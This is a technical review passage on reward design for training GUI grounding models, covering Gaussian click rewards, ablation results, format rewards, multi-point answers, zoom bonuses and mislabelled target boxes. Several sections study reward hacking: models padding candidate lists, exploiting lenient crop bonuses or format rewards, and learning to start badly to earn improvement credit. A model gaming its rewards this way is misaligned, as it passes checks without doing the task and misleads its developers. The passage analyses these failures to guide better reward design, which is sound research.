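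In one example, two 40-pixel icons are 8 pixels apart and equally likely to be the target, and the predicted box is the right size. Centering the box on one icon earns an average of 1.27 from the point and coverage rewards combined, while centering it on the midpoint between the icons earns 1.32. But a click at the midpoint always misses because it lands in the gap, whereas a click on one icon hits half the time. Under the point reward alone, choosing one icon scores higher, at 0.53 versus 0.49. Toolbars and icon grids often have gaps like this, so the coverage reward could encourage hedging where a wrong click is likely to trigger another command.

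No experiment has tested whether trained models do this. The calculation also assumes that the model is uncertain between the two elements, which should happen less often as it learns to recognise icons.

### Human clicks as a model for the reward

Tang and colleagues chose the Gaussian partly because of data on how people tap. They report that taps in Android in the Wild (AITW), a dataset of people operating phones, form a Gaussian pattern around the centres of their targets, with a mean of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.429. They relate this to Fitts' law, which describes how the time needed to point at a target grows with the target's distance and shrinks with its width. In their view, a reward that treats all hits alike doesn't reflect how people click.

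The figures don't strongly support α = 0.5. If people's clicks followed the reward's curve, only 68% would land within the target's width, and only 47% within both its width and height. People miss far less often than that. The paper's text gives the AITW figures without a unit. If the unit is half the element's width, 98% of taps fall within the width, which is plausible, but the matching α would be about 0.21. If the unit is the whole width, α would be 0.43, but about a quarter of taps would miss to the left or right.

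A deeper objection is that human clicks are spread out because people move imprecisely, and a model has no motor noise to allow for. People aim near the centre because their fingers may miss the intended point, and the centre leaves the most room for error. A model writes coordinates as digits, and software clicks exactly there. When tested at temperature 0, as in *GUI-G²*, the model gives its most probable digits without random sampling.

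A click near an element's edge normally works as well as one in the middle, so the distribution of clicks is also weak evidence of their quality. Kang and colleagues therefore define the task as predicting any point inside the element.

The scatter in a model's sampled answers is also some reason for it to aim for the centre. But the Gaussian reward assumes that this scatter grows in proportion to the element's width, which may not be true. The reward should therefore be judged by whether it trains better models.

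### What the ablations found

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct for one epoch on about 100,000 examples from four datasets of mobile, desktop and web interfaces. They used eight rollouts per instruction, a KL penalty with β = 0.04, α = 0.5 and a weight of 1 for each reward. The model had to answer with four coordinates and no written reasoning. *GUI-G²* reports that accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 dropped from 93.3% to 88.7% when the model reasoned first.

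The table gives the accuracy of the reward's variants on ScreenSpot-v2. The last three rows change only α, described here as *GUI-G²* prints it.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Point and coverage, weights 1 and 1, α = 0.5 | 93.3% |
| Point 0.8, coverage 0.2 | 92.2% |
| Point 0.2, coverage 0.8 | 91.8% |
| Point only | 92.1% |
| Coverage only | 90.2% |
| Gaussian reward only inside the target, 0 outside | 88.4% |
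| Fixed spread for all elements | 87.8% |
| "1σ": standard deviation of half the width | 91.4% |
| "2σ": standard deviation of twice the width | 92.9% |
| "3σ": standard deviation of three times the width | 92.2% |

The "1σ" row uses the same formula as the first row, since a standard deviation of half the width is α = 0.5, but the two scores differ by 1.9 points, or about 24 test items. *GUI-G²* also describes the 1σ setting as too restrictive and α = 0.5 as the best value. The AAAI conference version keeps both descriptions and both scores.

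There are two likely explanations. The runs may have used the same reward, in which case the 1.9-point difference measures how much accuracy varies between identical runs. Or the 1σ formula may be a misprint for a standard deviation equal to the full width, which would fit the pattern of the 2σ and 3σ rows. In that case, accuracy goes from 93.3% to 91.4%, 92.9% and 92.2% as the curve widens. It rises and falls without a clear trend, which also looks more like noise than a real advantage for one spread.

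Other measurements of noise differ. Lin and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models with three random seeds and reported standard deviations of up to 0.45 points in average accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2. Yuan and colleagues found that changing the seed moved accuracy by up to 2.6 points. The 1.2-point benefit of adding coverage to the point reward could well be real by the first measure but could easily be chance by the second.

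The weighting test provides some support for combining the two rewards. Accuracy rises from 90.2% with coverage alone to 91.8% and then 93.3% as the point reward's share increases, then falls to 92.2% and finally 92.1% with the point reward alone. This pattern is consistent with a real optimum, but each setting was run only once, and the best setting got only 14 more items right than the next best. The AAAI version omits the weighting test and adds a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 91.0%.

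Scores drop most when the reward is limited to the inside of the target or when the spread is fixed. *GUI-G²* takes the first drop as evidence that rewards should cover the whole screen, and the second that the spread should match the element. Both scores are below the 88.8% that *GUI-G²* lists for the untrained model, as are those of its own hit and IoU baselines. In a separate test with random rewards, the model still scored 87.9% after 3,000 steps, so training with a fixed spread did no better than training with random rewards.

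A shortage of signal doesn't explain that result well. A starting model that hits 88.8% of similar items should produce many groups with hits, and a reward that sometimes gives no signal should leave its accuracy roughly unchanged. Lian and colleagues report a gain from a reward that is also zero outside the box. The low scores suggest that something else went wrong in these runs, so the 4.9-point gap is a poor estimate of how much rewarding misses helps.

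*GUI-G²* doesn't give the value of its fixed spread, which determines the effect. But any single value, like a fixed radius, suits some element sizes and not others. With a spread of 20 pixels, which would suit a 40-pixel icon, a hit 100 pixels from the centre of an 800 × 600 panel would earn a point reward of about 0.000004. Scaling the spread with the element is therefore sound in principle, whatever the size of the gain.

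The ablations also suggest that guidance from far away is not the main benefit of Gaussian rewards. At 200 pixels from a 40-pixel icon, the point reward is 0.04 with the 2σ setting and 2 × 10⁻²² at α = 0.5. If it were the main benefit, the wider 2σ curve should have done clearly better, but it scored about five items lower.

Finer spatial feedback may have limited room to reduce the remaining errors. *GUI-G²* reports that 63 of 82 errors on ScreenSpot-v2 involved icons and 19 involved text, and concludes that the main difficulty is understanding what a symbol means, not locating it precisely. A model that has mistaken one icon for another gains little from learning to click nearer the wrong icon's centre.

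### Later versions of the reward

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, use the Gaussian rewards to train a model on mobile, then desktop, then web interfaces. They worry that a model rewarded only for matching the current targets will adapt too closely to the current layouts, so their method, GUI-AiF, adds a bonus for variety among the predictions in each group. The bonus combines the variance of the predicted centres with the average Bhattacharyya distance between pairs of predicted boxes. This distance is the negative logarithm of the coefficient used for coverage.

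GUI-AiF computes one bonus for the whole group and adds it to every rollout's advantage after normalisation. In a group with varied answers, a bonus of 0.7 raises a miss's advantage from −0.58 to +0.12, so training makes that miss more likely. Liu and colleagues found that the variety bonus and the accuracy rewards tend to move in opposite directions.

The method nevertheless improved results for a 3-billion-parameter model. After the mobile, desktop and web training stages, the model scored 83.5% on ScreenSpot-v2, compared with 80.3% for the Gaussian rewards alone. In a second test, which moved from normal to high resolution, it scored 19.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 16.7%. The gain required both parts of the bonus. On ScreenSpot-v2, using only the variance of the centres gave 80.3%, the same as no bonus, and using only the distance between boxes gave 77.8%.

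GUI-AC, from Lin and colleagues, keeps the two Gaussian rewards at α = 0.5 with equal weights, but adjusts training according to the share of rollouts whose total reward is at least 1.2 out of 2. When that share is low, it penalises confident mistakes more heavily and lets the probability of rare good answers rise further in one update. It reached 85.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 23.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, although its desktop and web training data differed from those Liu and colleagues describe.

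The threshold of 1.2 doesn't correspond to hitting the target. With a box of the right size, a miss directly to one side can pass with its centre up to 0.67 widths from the target's centre. A hit at a corner earns only 1.15 and fails. (The formula printed for coverage in *GUI-AC* also has the size penalty outside the exponential. Moving it back inside keeps the reward between 0 and 1, as the paper says it should be.)

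Other designs use only the bell curve. *GUICrafter* (2026) trains on screenshots without annotated instructions, where a click on any interactive element could count as correct. Such elements cover so much of a typical screen that a hit reward would be too lenient, so the method uses a Gaussian point reward around the nearest one. *GUI-Eyes* uses a much wider curve to reward its choice of regions to enlarge. The spread is 1.6 times the target's diagonal, or about 91 pixels for a 40-pixel icon, which suits this task because the region only needs to be roughly right.

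*SSL* (2026), by contrast, gives a reward only inside the target. Its Gaussian curve is a third as wide as the one in *GUI-G²*, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the box's width, and it divides the box into zones by the height of the curve. The innermost zone covers only about 9% of the box, which strongly pushes the model towards the exact centre.

Li and colleagues combine the Gaussian curve with a hit reward in *GUI-C²*. Their click score gives 0.6 for a hit and up to 0.4 for closeness on the curve, so near misses still earn a graded reward, but every hit earns more than every miss. The score also discourages clicking between neighbouring icons. If the curve had the same spread as in *GUI-G²*, clicking between the two 40-pixel icons with an 8-pixel gap would earn 0.19, while clicking one of them would earn an average of 0.51.

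## Format rewards and other ways to score without clicking better

Besides the usual reward for correct syntax, some training recipes add a reward for zooming in or allow several candidate clicks per answer. A model can raise its score through any of these without clicking more accurately.

### Why syntax earns a reward

A program has to find the coordinates in the model's text before it can score them. In the default setup that Kang and colleagues tested, the model had to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Output that matched this pattern exactly earned a format reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The location check then looked for a list of four numbers in square brackets, so a correct box in round brackets earned nothing for location.

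The tags also push the model to reason before it answers. Lu and colleagues included the format reward in *UI-R1* partly to encourage this reasoning, which they consider important to how the model improves.

### When a group learns only syntax

Suppose all eight clicks in a group miss, and only four of the answers are readable. With the hit reward alone, the group would provide no training signal. With a format reward, the readable answers have an advantage of +1 and the unreadable ones −1, the same as if there had been four hits and four misses. These advantages reflect only formatting, but the update also makes the four readable wrong clicks more likely, because the advantage applies to every part of an answer, including its coordinates.

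A small weight on the format reward doesn't help here, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight. The weight does matter when a group contains a hit. The table compares this group, which has no hits, with one that has one hit, three readable misses and four unreadable answers.

| Format weight (a hit earns 1) | One hit: hit | One hit: readable miss | One hit: unreadable | No hits: readable miss | No hits: unreadable |
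|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.21 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |

With a format-reward weight of 1, training reinforces three wrong clicks along with the correct one, and in this group any weight above 0.25 has the same effect. Even without a format reward, unreadable answers lose probability as long as some other answer hits (bottom row).

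The problem fades as the model learns the syntax, because a format reward that every answer earns cancels out. Luo and colleagues saw this in *GUI-R1*, where the format reward levelled off early and the accuracy reward then accounted for most of the differences in reward between answers.

### Is there evidence of gaming?

The arithmetic shows how a format reward could misdirect training, but clear cases of a GUI model exploiting one are hard to find. The closest claim is about a different kind of partial credit. *BTL-UI* (2025) warns that rewarding the type of action separately from its details, such as the click's coordinates, causes reward hacking. A model could earn the type reward on every clicking task just by choosing to click. *BTL-UI* therefore gives its action reward only when both the type and the details are right.

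*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems, rewarding one only for following the format and the other for correct answers. Their scores rose together for about 15 steps, and this early gain came from learning how to present an answer. The format-only model then hardly improved, even after 100 steps.

Learning the format can also inflate the apparent benefit of training a grounding model. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 1.27% on ScreenSpot-Pro before training because it didn't reliably follow the required format and zooming procedure. After supervised training on about 35,000 examples, it scored 78.56%. Another starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 69.26% before training, so most of the 77-point rise probably came from learning to follow instructions. Reporting the share of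 readable answers, and the hit rate among them, would separate format learning from more accurate clicking.

### What format rewards change in practice

Tang and colleagues added a format reward of 1 for answers with exactly four coordinates. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 93.2% with this reward and 93.3% without it, a difference of about one test item. The starting model could probably already write four numbers reliably, in which case the reward would have cancelled out in nearly every group.

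Their comparison of models with and without written reasoning is harder to interpret. The reasoning model, which scored 4.6 points lower, also received a reward for using the reasoning tags. The lower score could therefore come from the reasoning, the extra reward or both. (The format reward in *GTA1* likewise enforces reasoning.)

Kang and colleagues kept the format reward but made it more lenient. They also stopped requiring a particular style for the coordinates. Each of the two reasoning tags counts for a quarter of their soft reward. The opening answer tag, the closing answer tag and the right number of coordinates between them count for a sixth each. Accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 79.2% to 79.9%, a gain of about nine items.

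That gain is small enough to be noise, and the experiment changed the partial credit and the parsing together. The looser parsing is easier to justify, because it stops training from discouraging a correct answer because of its brackets. Partial credit can have no effect once advantages are divided by the standard deviation. If eight answers all miss and one lacks a closing reasoning tag, that answer's format reward is 0.75 instead of 1, but its advantage is −2.65, the same as if its format reward were 0.

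Format matters more when an agent makes a series of tool calls, because one malformed call can make the whole attempt fail. *Agent World Model* (2026), which trains tool-using agents in synthetic environments, reports that without a format reward, more than 20% of outputs had format errors after 50 training steps. With the reward, errors quickly fell to a low level and attempts took about 27% less time.

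The evidence for computer-use agents is more mixed. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), removing the format reward lowered the average score across eight benchmarks from 53.4 to 52.2 but raised the scores on four of them.

### Choosing a fix

A small format weight works best when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues use a weight of 0.1 in *GUI-C²* because correct formatting is necessary but shouldn't outweigh accuracy. Yao and colleagues use the same weight and give half credit to answers that only a more forgiving parser can read. Both methods subtract only the group's mean. In a group with no hits and four unreadable answers, the format term contributes advantages of ±0.05, whereas dividing by the standard deviation would make them ±1.

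Another option is to score location only when the format is valid, as *InfiGUI-G1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does. A malformed answer then gets no reward for its coordinates. This alone doesn't prevent the syntax-only update, because a correctly formatted miss can still get the format reward.

A developer could prevent this by rewarding correct syntax only when the click has earned some reward for location, as Lian and colleagues do for reasoning of a suitable length. A group with eight misses would then again provide no training signal. The drawback is that a model with few hits would get little help in learning the format, so it would need supervised training first.

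For a model that outputs one click and already follows the syntax, the simplest choice is to leave out the format reward. A lenient parser is useful either way. A format reward is easier to justify when the model writes long answers or calls tools, although it may not be enough even then.

### When the syntax breaks down during training

Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Spotlight*, ran into the opposite problem. Their model narrows its view of the screen over several turns, using one tool to crop a rectangle, another to extract a quarter of the image, and a third to find a colour. The reward is a weighted sum of five terms:

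| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Final click hits the target | 0.30 |
| IoU between each crop and the target | 0.25 |
| Extracted quarter contains the whole target | 0.05 |
| Colour search finds a window covering the target | 0.20 |
| Tool call has valid syntax | 0.20 |

The model first learned to use the tools from 2,561 worked examples. During reinforcement learning with standard GRPO or a close variant, GSPO, performance began to oscillate after about 300 steps. The model broke the tool-call syntax more and more often, and accuracy gradually fell.

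Lei and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. As the model explores, it produces more calls that the program can't parse, which makes the rewards sparse and erratic. The updates then become noisier and degrade the model further.

The fix was to add a cross-entropy term computed only on correct, properly formatted answers, so in effect the model also does supervised learning on its own successes. With this term, accuracy kept improving instead of declining.

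The cross-entropy term can work where a format reward fails because it doesn't depend on reward differences within the group. If all the answers are correct and readable, their advantages may be close to zero, but the cross-entropy term still reinforces their syntax. It can't help once the model stops producing successful answers, so it has to be in place before the syntax breaks down.

Lei and colleagues gave the term a weight of 1 at first, then reduced the weight to 0.01 for a final stage on high-resolution screens. In that stage they also drew equal numbers of successful examples for each tool, so that the most common tool wouldn't dominate.

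### Several guesses in one answer

*InfiGUI-G1* lets the model list several candidate points in one answer to help it find elements it would rarely choose first. For example, when told to search for an object with the camera, a model may keep clicking the Camera icon although the right choice is Google Lens.

If the list has N points and the first one to hit is in position k, the location reward is

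$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{N k}} & \text{if any point hits} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{N} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct click on its own earns 1. It earns 0.71 if an unnecessary second point follows it, and 0.50 if it comes second in a list of two. The accuracy test counts only the first point.

The penalty for missing shrinks as the list gets longer, which encourages the model to try more candidates when it is unsure, but can also reward it for adding useless ones. Suppose the model's first choice is right half the time. If it gives only that point, its average reward is 0. Adding a second point that is always wrong raises the average to 0.10, because it halves the penalty for a miss but cuts the reward for a hit by only 29%. A useless second point raises the average reward whenever the first has less than about a 63% chance of being right.

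Liu and colleagues block one form of padding by setting the location reward to −1 if any three points lie almost on a straight line. Without this rule, the model wrote much longer lists of points and its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell.

| Model and training | Average number of points | Accuracy of the first point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, full method | 2.1 | 45.2% |
| 3 billion, no straight-line penalty | 6.6 | 35.3% |
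| 3 billion, one point per answer | 1.0 | 40.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, full method | 2.0 | 51.9% |
| 7 billion, no straight-line penalty | 8.2 | 37.0% |
| 7 billion, one point per answer | 1.0 | 46.5% |

Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the evidence for it is much stronger here than with format rewards. The longer lists were no better at finding the target. For the smaller model, at least one point hit the target in 44.1% of cases, compared with 52.0% for the full method.

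The rule doesn't remove the incentive to pad the list. It never applies to a list of two points, which may be one reason the trained models average about two. It also wouldn't apply to a longer list in which no three points line up.

The reward also needs to depend on the order of the points. When Liu and colleagues removed k from the formula, the smaller model's list contained a hit 47.6% of the time, but its first point hit only 38.1% of the time. A test that accepted any point on the list would also inflate these models' scores, giving the 7-billion-parameter model 58.0% instead of 51.9% with no change in its first click.

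### Paying a model to zoom

Li and colleagues argue that an IoU reward makes crops too tight, and that rewarding a crop for covering the target makes crops too large and full of irrelevant context.

Yao and colleagues combine both kinds of reward for a model that can make up to three crops before clicking. For targets covering less than 5% of the image, a bonus of 0.2 is available if the final click hits and at least one turn's crops reach a relevance score of 0.2. That score is

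$$Q = 0.6\,\mathrm{IoU} + 0.4 \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the crop contains the target's centre} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any crop containing the centre scores at least 0.4, so even a crop of nearly the whole screen can earn the bonus. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on a separate reward, weighted at 0.3, to favour tighter crops. This reward is the best IoU among the crops minus 0.05 for each crop, with further deductions for nearly identical consecutive crops and for ending with a worse crop than the first.

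For small targets, the second reward adds little. With a 76-pixel target on a 3840 × 2160 screen, a crop covering a quarter of the screen earns the full bonus of 0.20 and nothing for IoU. A square crop twice the target's width and height earns 0.26 in total. The model can get most of the available credit without choosing a precise region.

Crops earn a reward only when the final click hits, which limits the damage. The same condition applies to another reward, from a language model that grades the written reasoning. That model receives neither the images nor the target box, so a convincing but false description of a crop could score well.

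Requiring a hit has a less clear effect on click accuracy. With the zoom bonus, requiring a hit for the IoU-based reward raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 79.57% to 79.70%, a difference of about two items. With the reasoning grader, it lowered accuracy from 81.09% to 79.82%, a difference of about 20 items.

*GUI-C²* instead rewards each zoom for improving on the best earlier click and penalises it for making the click worse. Rewarding improvement could encourage a model to start badly, because a poor first click leaves more room to improve. *GUI-C²* reduces this risk by applying each zoom's reward only to the text the model writes at that stage, so the first click gets no credit for later progress.

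Models can also learn to start badly from their worked examples. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, trained a model to draw a box around an object in a photograph and then correct it twice. Their first worked examples began with artificially displaced boxes, and during reinforcement learning the model produced poor first boxes. Tripathy and Krishnan fixed this by building the examples from the model's real mistakes.

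### A penalty that grows with the reward

Kang and colleagues tried a more general brake on over-optimisation. They argue that high-reward answers are the likeliest to pull the model too far from its starting point, so they scale each answer's KL penalty by its reward:

$$J_i = A_i - \frac{r_i}{m}\,\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here m is the highest possible reward, 2 in their setup. A well-formed hit gets the full penalty, a well-formed miss gets half, and an answer that receives no reward gets no penalty.

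| KL coefficient β | Scaled by reward | Accuracy on ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4% |
| 0 | No | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5% |

Scaling the penalty raised accuracy by 1.8 points at β = 0.0001, but the last row gives reason to doubt that gain. At β = 0.000001 the penalty is almost zero, so accuracy should be close to the 84.7% from training without a penalty, but it was 7.2 points lower. Either results vary widely between runs or something else went wrong in that run, and in both cases a 1.8-point difference is weak evidence.

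The method also applies the same scaling factor to a hit earned by a useful change in the model as to one that accompanies an unwanted change, such as a shrinking box. It may slow an exploit, but the exploit still earns a higher reward.

### How many terms are too many?

Adding a reward term to close one loophole can open another, and the terms can also conflict with each other. Hu and colleagues warn that overly dense rewards lead to reward hacking, while sparse ones make learning harder.

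Tripathy and Krishnan first used six reward terms, covering improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, regression and stagnation, with 15 adjustable settings in total. Training was unstable, the terms partly cancelled each other, and the updates were noisy. Training became stable when they replaced all six terms with the IoU of the final box plus 0.1 times the share of boxes that a program could read.

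Tripathy and Krishnan describe their experiment as an early one and give no accuracy scores for the six-term version. It also used photographs and repeated corrections, so it doesn't establish a limit on the number of reward terms for GUI grounding. Yao and colleagues trained successfully with five terms, as did Lei and colleagues after adding the cross-entropy loss. In Tripathy and Krishnan's experiment, the overlap between terms may have mattered more than the number of terms, since several of them scored how the box changed from one step to the next.

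A developer who needs several reward terms should log each one separately, along with the hit rate and anything the model could inflate, such as the number of candidate points, the number of crops or the area they cover. If a term rises while the hit rate stays flat, the developer can set that term's weight to zero in a short training run to see whether the clicks get worse.

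## When the labelled target is wrong or incomplete

Every reward described so far treats the target box as correct. But some boxes are in the wrong place, and others mark only one of several elements that would satisfy the instruction. *GUI-Libra* estimates that roughly 20% of AndroidControl contains errors, counting wrong action types as well as wrong coordinates. The harm from a bad box depends partly on which reward is used.

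### What a shifted box does to each reward

If the labelled box for a 40-pixel-wide element is the right size but 15 pixels too far to the right, a click at the element's true centre still falls inside the box and gets the full hit reward. With the spread used in *GUI-G²*, the Gaussian point reward for the same click is only 0.75.

If the label is shifted by 25 pixels, its centre lies 5 pixels outside the element, so a reward that peaks at that centre trains the model to miss the element.

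| Label shift | Position of the click | Lands on the element? | Hit reward | Gaussian point reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 px | Element's true centre | Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| 15 px | Label's centre | Yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| 25 px | Element's true centre | Yes | 0 | 0.46 |
| 25 px | Middle of the overlap | Yes | 1 | 0.82 |
| 25 px | Label's centre | No | 1 | 1.00 |

The hit reward can also train a model to miss when the label is off by 25 pixels. The labelled box and the real element overlap by only 15 pixels, so most of the positions that earn the reward are misses, and a click at the element's true centre earns nothing. But a click in the overlap earns the full reward, so the hit reward doesn't push a model that reliably clicks there off the element. The Gaussian reward is higher for a miss at the label's centre than for any click on the element.

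When clicks scatter widely, the hit reward also favours aiming at the centre of the shifted label instead of the element's centre. With the 15-pixel shift and a standard deviation of 10 pixels, moving the aim from the element's centre to the label's centre raises the share of rewarded clicks from 69% to 95%, but lowers the share that land on the element from 95% to 69%. At a standard deviation of 3 pixels, aiming at the element's centre already earns the reward 95% of the time.

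A reward that favours the centre of the labelled box can push the model towards a wrong label even when every click is a hit. Suppose the label is 15 pixels too far right, and a good model places four clicks 2 pixels left of the true centre and four 2 pixels right of it. All eight earn the hit reward, so the group produces no update and the bad label does no harm. The Gaussian point reward gives the left-hand clicks 0.70 and the right-hand clicks 0.81, which become advantages of −1 and +1 and push the model's clicks to the right.

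Across a dataset, small errors may partly cancel. If left and right shifts of 15 pixels are equally common and the model can't predict the direction, the average Gaussian reward still peaks at the true centre. A consistent error is worse. For example, a tool might record every box before a banner pushes the page down. The model can learn that offset and will then repeat it on every similar page.

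With the 15-pixel shift, a box drawn perfectly around the real element has an IoU of 0.45 with the label, so it gets zero reward under an overlap reward with a threshold of 0.5.

The same shift in pixels matters less on a large element. If the label on a 136-pixel-wide element is shifted by 15 pixels, the Gaussian point reward at the true centre falls only to 0.98. The same shift on a 10-pixel icon would put the label entirely outside the icon.

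### Removing bad boxes before training

The desktop and web boxes used in *GTA1* usually come from a page's code or from accessibility data, the description of the interface that software provides for tools such as screen readers. These boxes can disagree with the screenshot because of animations, timing differences or slow rendering. To find such cases, Yang and colleagues run OmniParser, a program that detects interface elements in an image, and compare its boxes with the label. They discard the item if

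$$\max_i\, \mathrm{IoU}(b_{\text{label}},\, b_i) < 0.3$$

where the b_i are all the boxes that OmniParser found. An item stays in the training set if at least one detected box overlaps the label well enough.

The threshold suits sideways shifts well. If the detector outlines the element exactly, the IoU falls below 0.3 once the label has moved by 54% of the element's width, just after the label's centre leaves the element at 50%. For the 40-pixel element, the rule keeps the label shifted by 15 pixels (IoU 0.45) and removes the one shifted by 25 pixels (IoU 0.23).

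The rule works much less well on a crowded toolbar, because the label may overlap a neighbouring icon. Suppose 40-pixel icons stand in a row with 8-pixel gaps. A label shifted by 30 pixels has an IoU of only 0.14 with its own icon but 0.38 with the next one, so the rule keeps the item. A 48-pixel shift would put the label exactly on the wrong icon. Of the shifts up to that size, the rule removes only those between about 22 and 26 pixels.

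The rule can also discard good labels when the detector misses an element or outlines it differently. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people check OmniParser's output on 100 screenshots. On 87 of them, false detections made up at most 5% of the elements. The check didn't count missed elements, which are the errors that would remove good training items from *GTA1*'s data. The ablations in *GTA1*'s main text don't include a model trained on uncleaned data, so the benefit of the cleaning is unknown.

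A check that uses the instruction can catch a label on the wrong icon. *GUI-Libra* has a 32-billion-parameter model predict a box from a description of the intended element, and keeps a training step only if the recorded click falls inside that box. An earlier filter has a smaller model attempt each step ten times and removes steps where fewer than 30% of its answers match the recorded action.

Together, the two filters removed about half of the data. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy on AndroidControl's high-level tasks by 4.5 points after supervised training. The larger model's boxes also become the target boxes for reinforcement learning, so its mistakes can enter the reward.

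To find labels that may be wrong, Zhang and colleagues look for training items on which two grounding models click the same element instead of the labelled one. They then ask a third model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, whether the label or the click fits the instruction. This check is needed because models often make the same mistakes. Across the five datasets they studied, several models chose the same wrong element on 55% to 79% of the items that at least two of ten models missed.

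A simpler option, which needs no detector, is to postpone suspicious items. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes leaving items with a pass rate of zero out of early training, because these items include both wrong labels and hard cases. This won't catch a label shifted by 15 pixels, because a good model still hits it regularly.

Some faults are in the screenshot rather than the box. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a process for repairing recordings of people using software, which keeps examples that a filter would throw away. The process replaces a screenshot with a later frame if the page is only half drawn, or with an earlier one if the cursor or a highlight already reveals the target.

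### Training on a model's own guesses

*Learning from Reliable Negatives* gives the most direct comparison of rewards under bad labels. It uses the model's most confident answer as a pseudo-label instead of a human label. Out of 16 answers, the method picks the one whose coordinate digits have the highest average probability. In a test with 12 answers per instruction, about 84% of the points chosen this way were correct on ScreenSpot-v2.

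The comparison used a 3-billion-parameter model that scored 82.1% before training. The binary reward gave 1 to answers that missed the pseudo-label by no more than 5% of the screen's dimensions. The distance reward increased continuously as the answer got closer to the pseudo-label. The IoU reward measured the overlap between an ellipse around the answer and an ellipse around the pseudo-label. The table gives accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2, whose screenshots also served as the training data.

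| Reward | 50 steps | 100 steps | 159 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.9% |
| Distance | 87.7% | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| IoU | 87.1% | 87.4% | 87.7% |

The distance reward did as well as the binary one at first, but by step 159, the end of one pass over the data, it was 3.7 points behind, or about 47 test items. The IoU reward was 1.2 points behind, a gap small enough that it could come from the training seed.

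*Learning from Reliable Negatives* attributes this to continuous rewards pushing the model to match the pseudo-label exactly. Even a correct pseudo-label is rarely at the element's centre, so matching it introduces a bias, and matching a wrong one makes the error worse.

GRPO compares rewards within a group of answers, so once every answer in a group falls within the binary reward's radius, only the distance reward still moves the answers. More answers fell within that radius as training went on. This could explain why the distance reward did harm mainly in the later steps, though the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the wrong pseudo-labels.

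Human labels and pseudo-labels go wrong in different ways, so the result is only limited evidence about human labels. Correct pseudo-labels lay within about 2% of the screen from the target's centre, while wrong ones stayed about 40% away. A human label may instead be off by half an element. Unlike human labels, pseudo-labels also depend on the model's current predictions, so training can reinforce a mistake that then produces the next pseudo-label.

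The correct pseudo-labels are the closer match to the earlier example, because 2% of a 1,280-pixel-wide screen is about 26 pixels, similar to the shifts there. The experiment therefore somewhat supports using a flat reward when boxes are slightly off, but it doesn't show how large the benefit would be with human labels.

The same work tested learning only from answers far from the pseudo-label, on the grounds that a distant answer is almost certainly wrong. With the 3-billion-parameter model, this scored slightly lower on ScreenSpot-v2, at 88.5%, and slightly higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, at 32.7% against 32.1%. Learning only from answers near the pseudo-label was worse, at 86.7% on ScreenSpot-v2.

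### When another element does the same thing

Even an accurately placed box can be incomplete, because clicking elsewhere may have the same effect. In a list of commits, every row may link to the same author's profile, but the annotation marks only one of those links. Clicking a form field's text label may also activate the field beside it. Yuan and colleagues therefore count a click as correct if it has the same effect as clicking the annotated target.

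They test this by running the clicks in a browser. Their program hovers over a point, records the page, clicks, waits for the page to settle and records it again. It then labels the effect with the first category that applies: navigation to another page, a new window, a request to change data on the server, a dialog, a visible change or nothing. The program blocks navigation and changes to the server, so each click starts from the same state.

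A target's correct effect is the most common result of clicking inside its box. Running about a thousand clicks per page maps every place where a click has this effect. On Gitea, 15.1% of working targets had another element with the same effect. On Oscar, an online shop, the share was 27.5%, often because a product's picture and title opened the same page.

Yuan and colleagues then executed the predictions of three strong models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. About one in five clicks outside the box had the expected effect on Gitea, and about one in three on Oscar. Counting these clicks as correct raised each model's accuracy by roughly two points on both sites. As a check, they also executed a click at the centre of every box, which had the expected effect 98.1% of the time on Gitea and 98.7% on Oscar.

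The instructions could have inflated these shares because they followed a fixed pattern, such as asking for a click on the link with a certain text, and duplicate links often have the same text. When a language model rewrote the instructions as ordinary tasks, the share fell to 14.3% on Gitea but was 34.8% on Oscar. So the effect doesn't depend on the wording, at least on these two sites.

How often a click outside the labelled target is still correct depends on the platform. ScreenSpot-v2 uses screenshots, which can't be clicked, so people judged a sample of the misses without knowing which model had made them. They accepted 14.4% of the misses on web pages but only about 1% on mobile and desktop screens, or 6.4% overall. Web pages often have several places to click for the same action, while native apps usually have one.

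The share was also much higher for strong models. It was 20.6% for misses that included a click from one of the three larger models, and 2.9% for misses made only by 3-billion-parameter models. Strong models make fewer real mistakes, so equivalent clicks make up a larger share of their misses.

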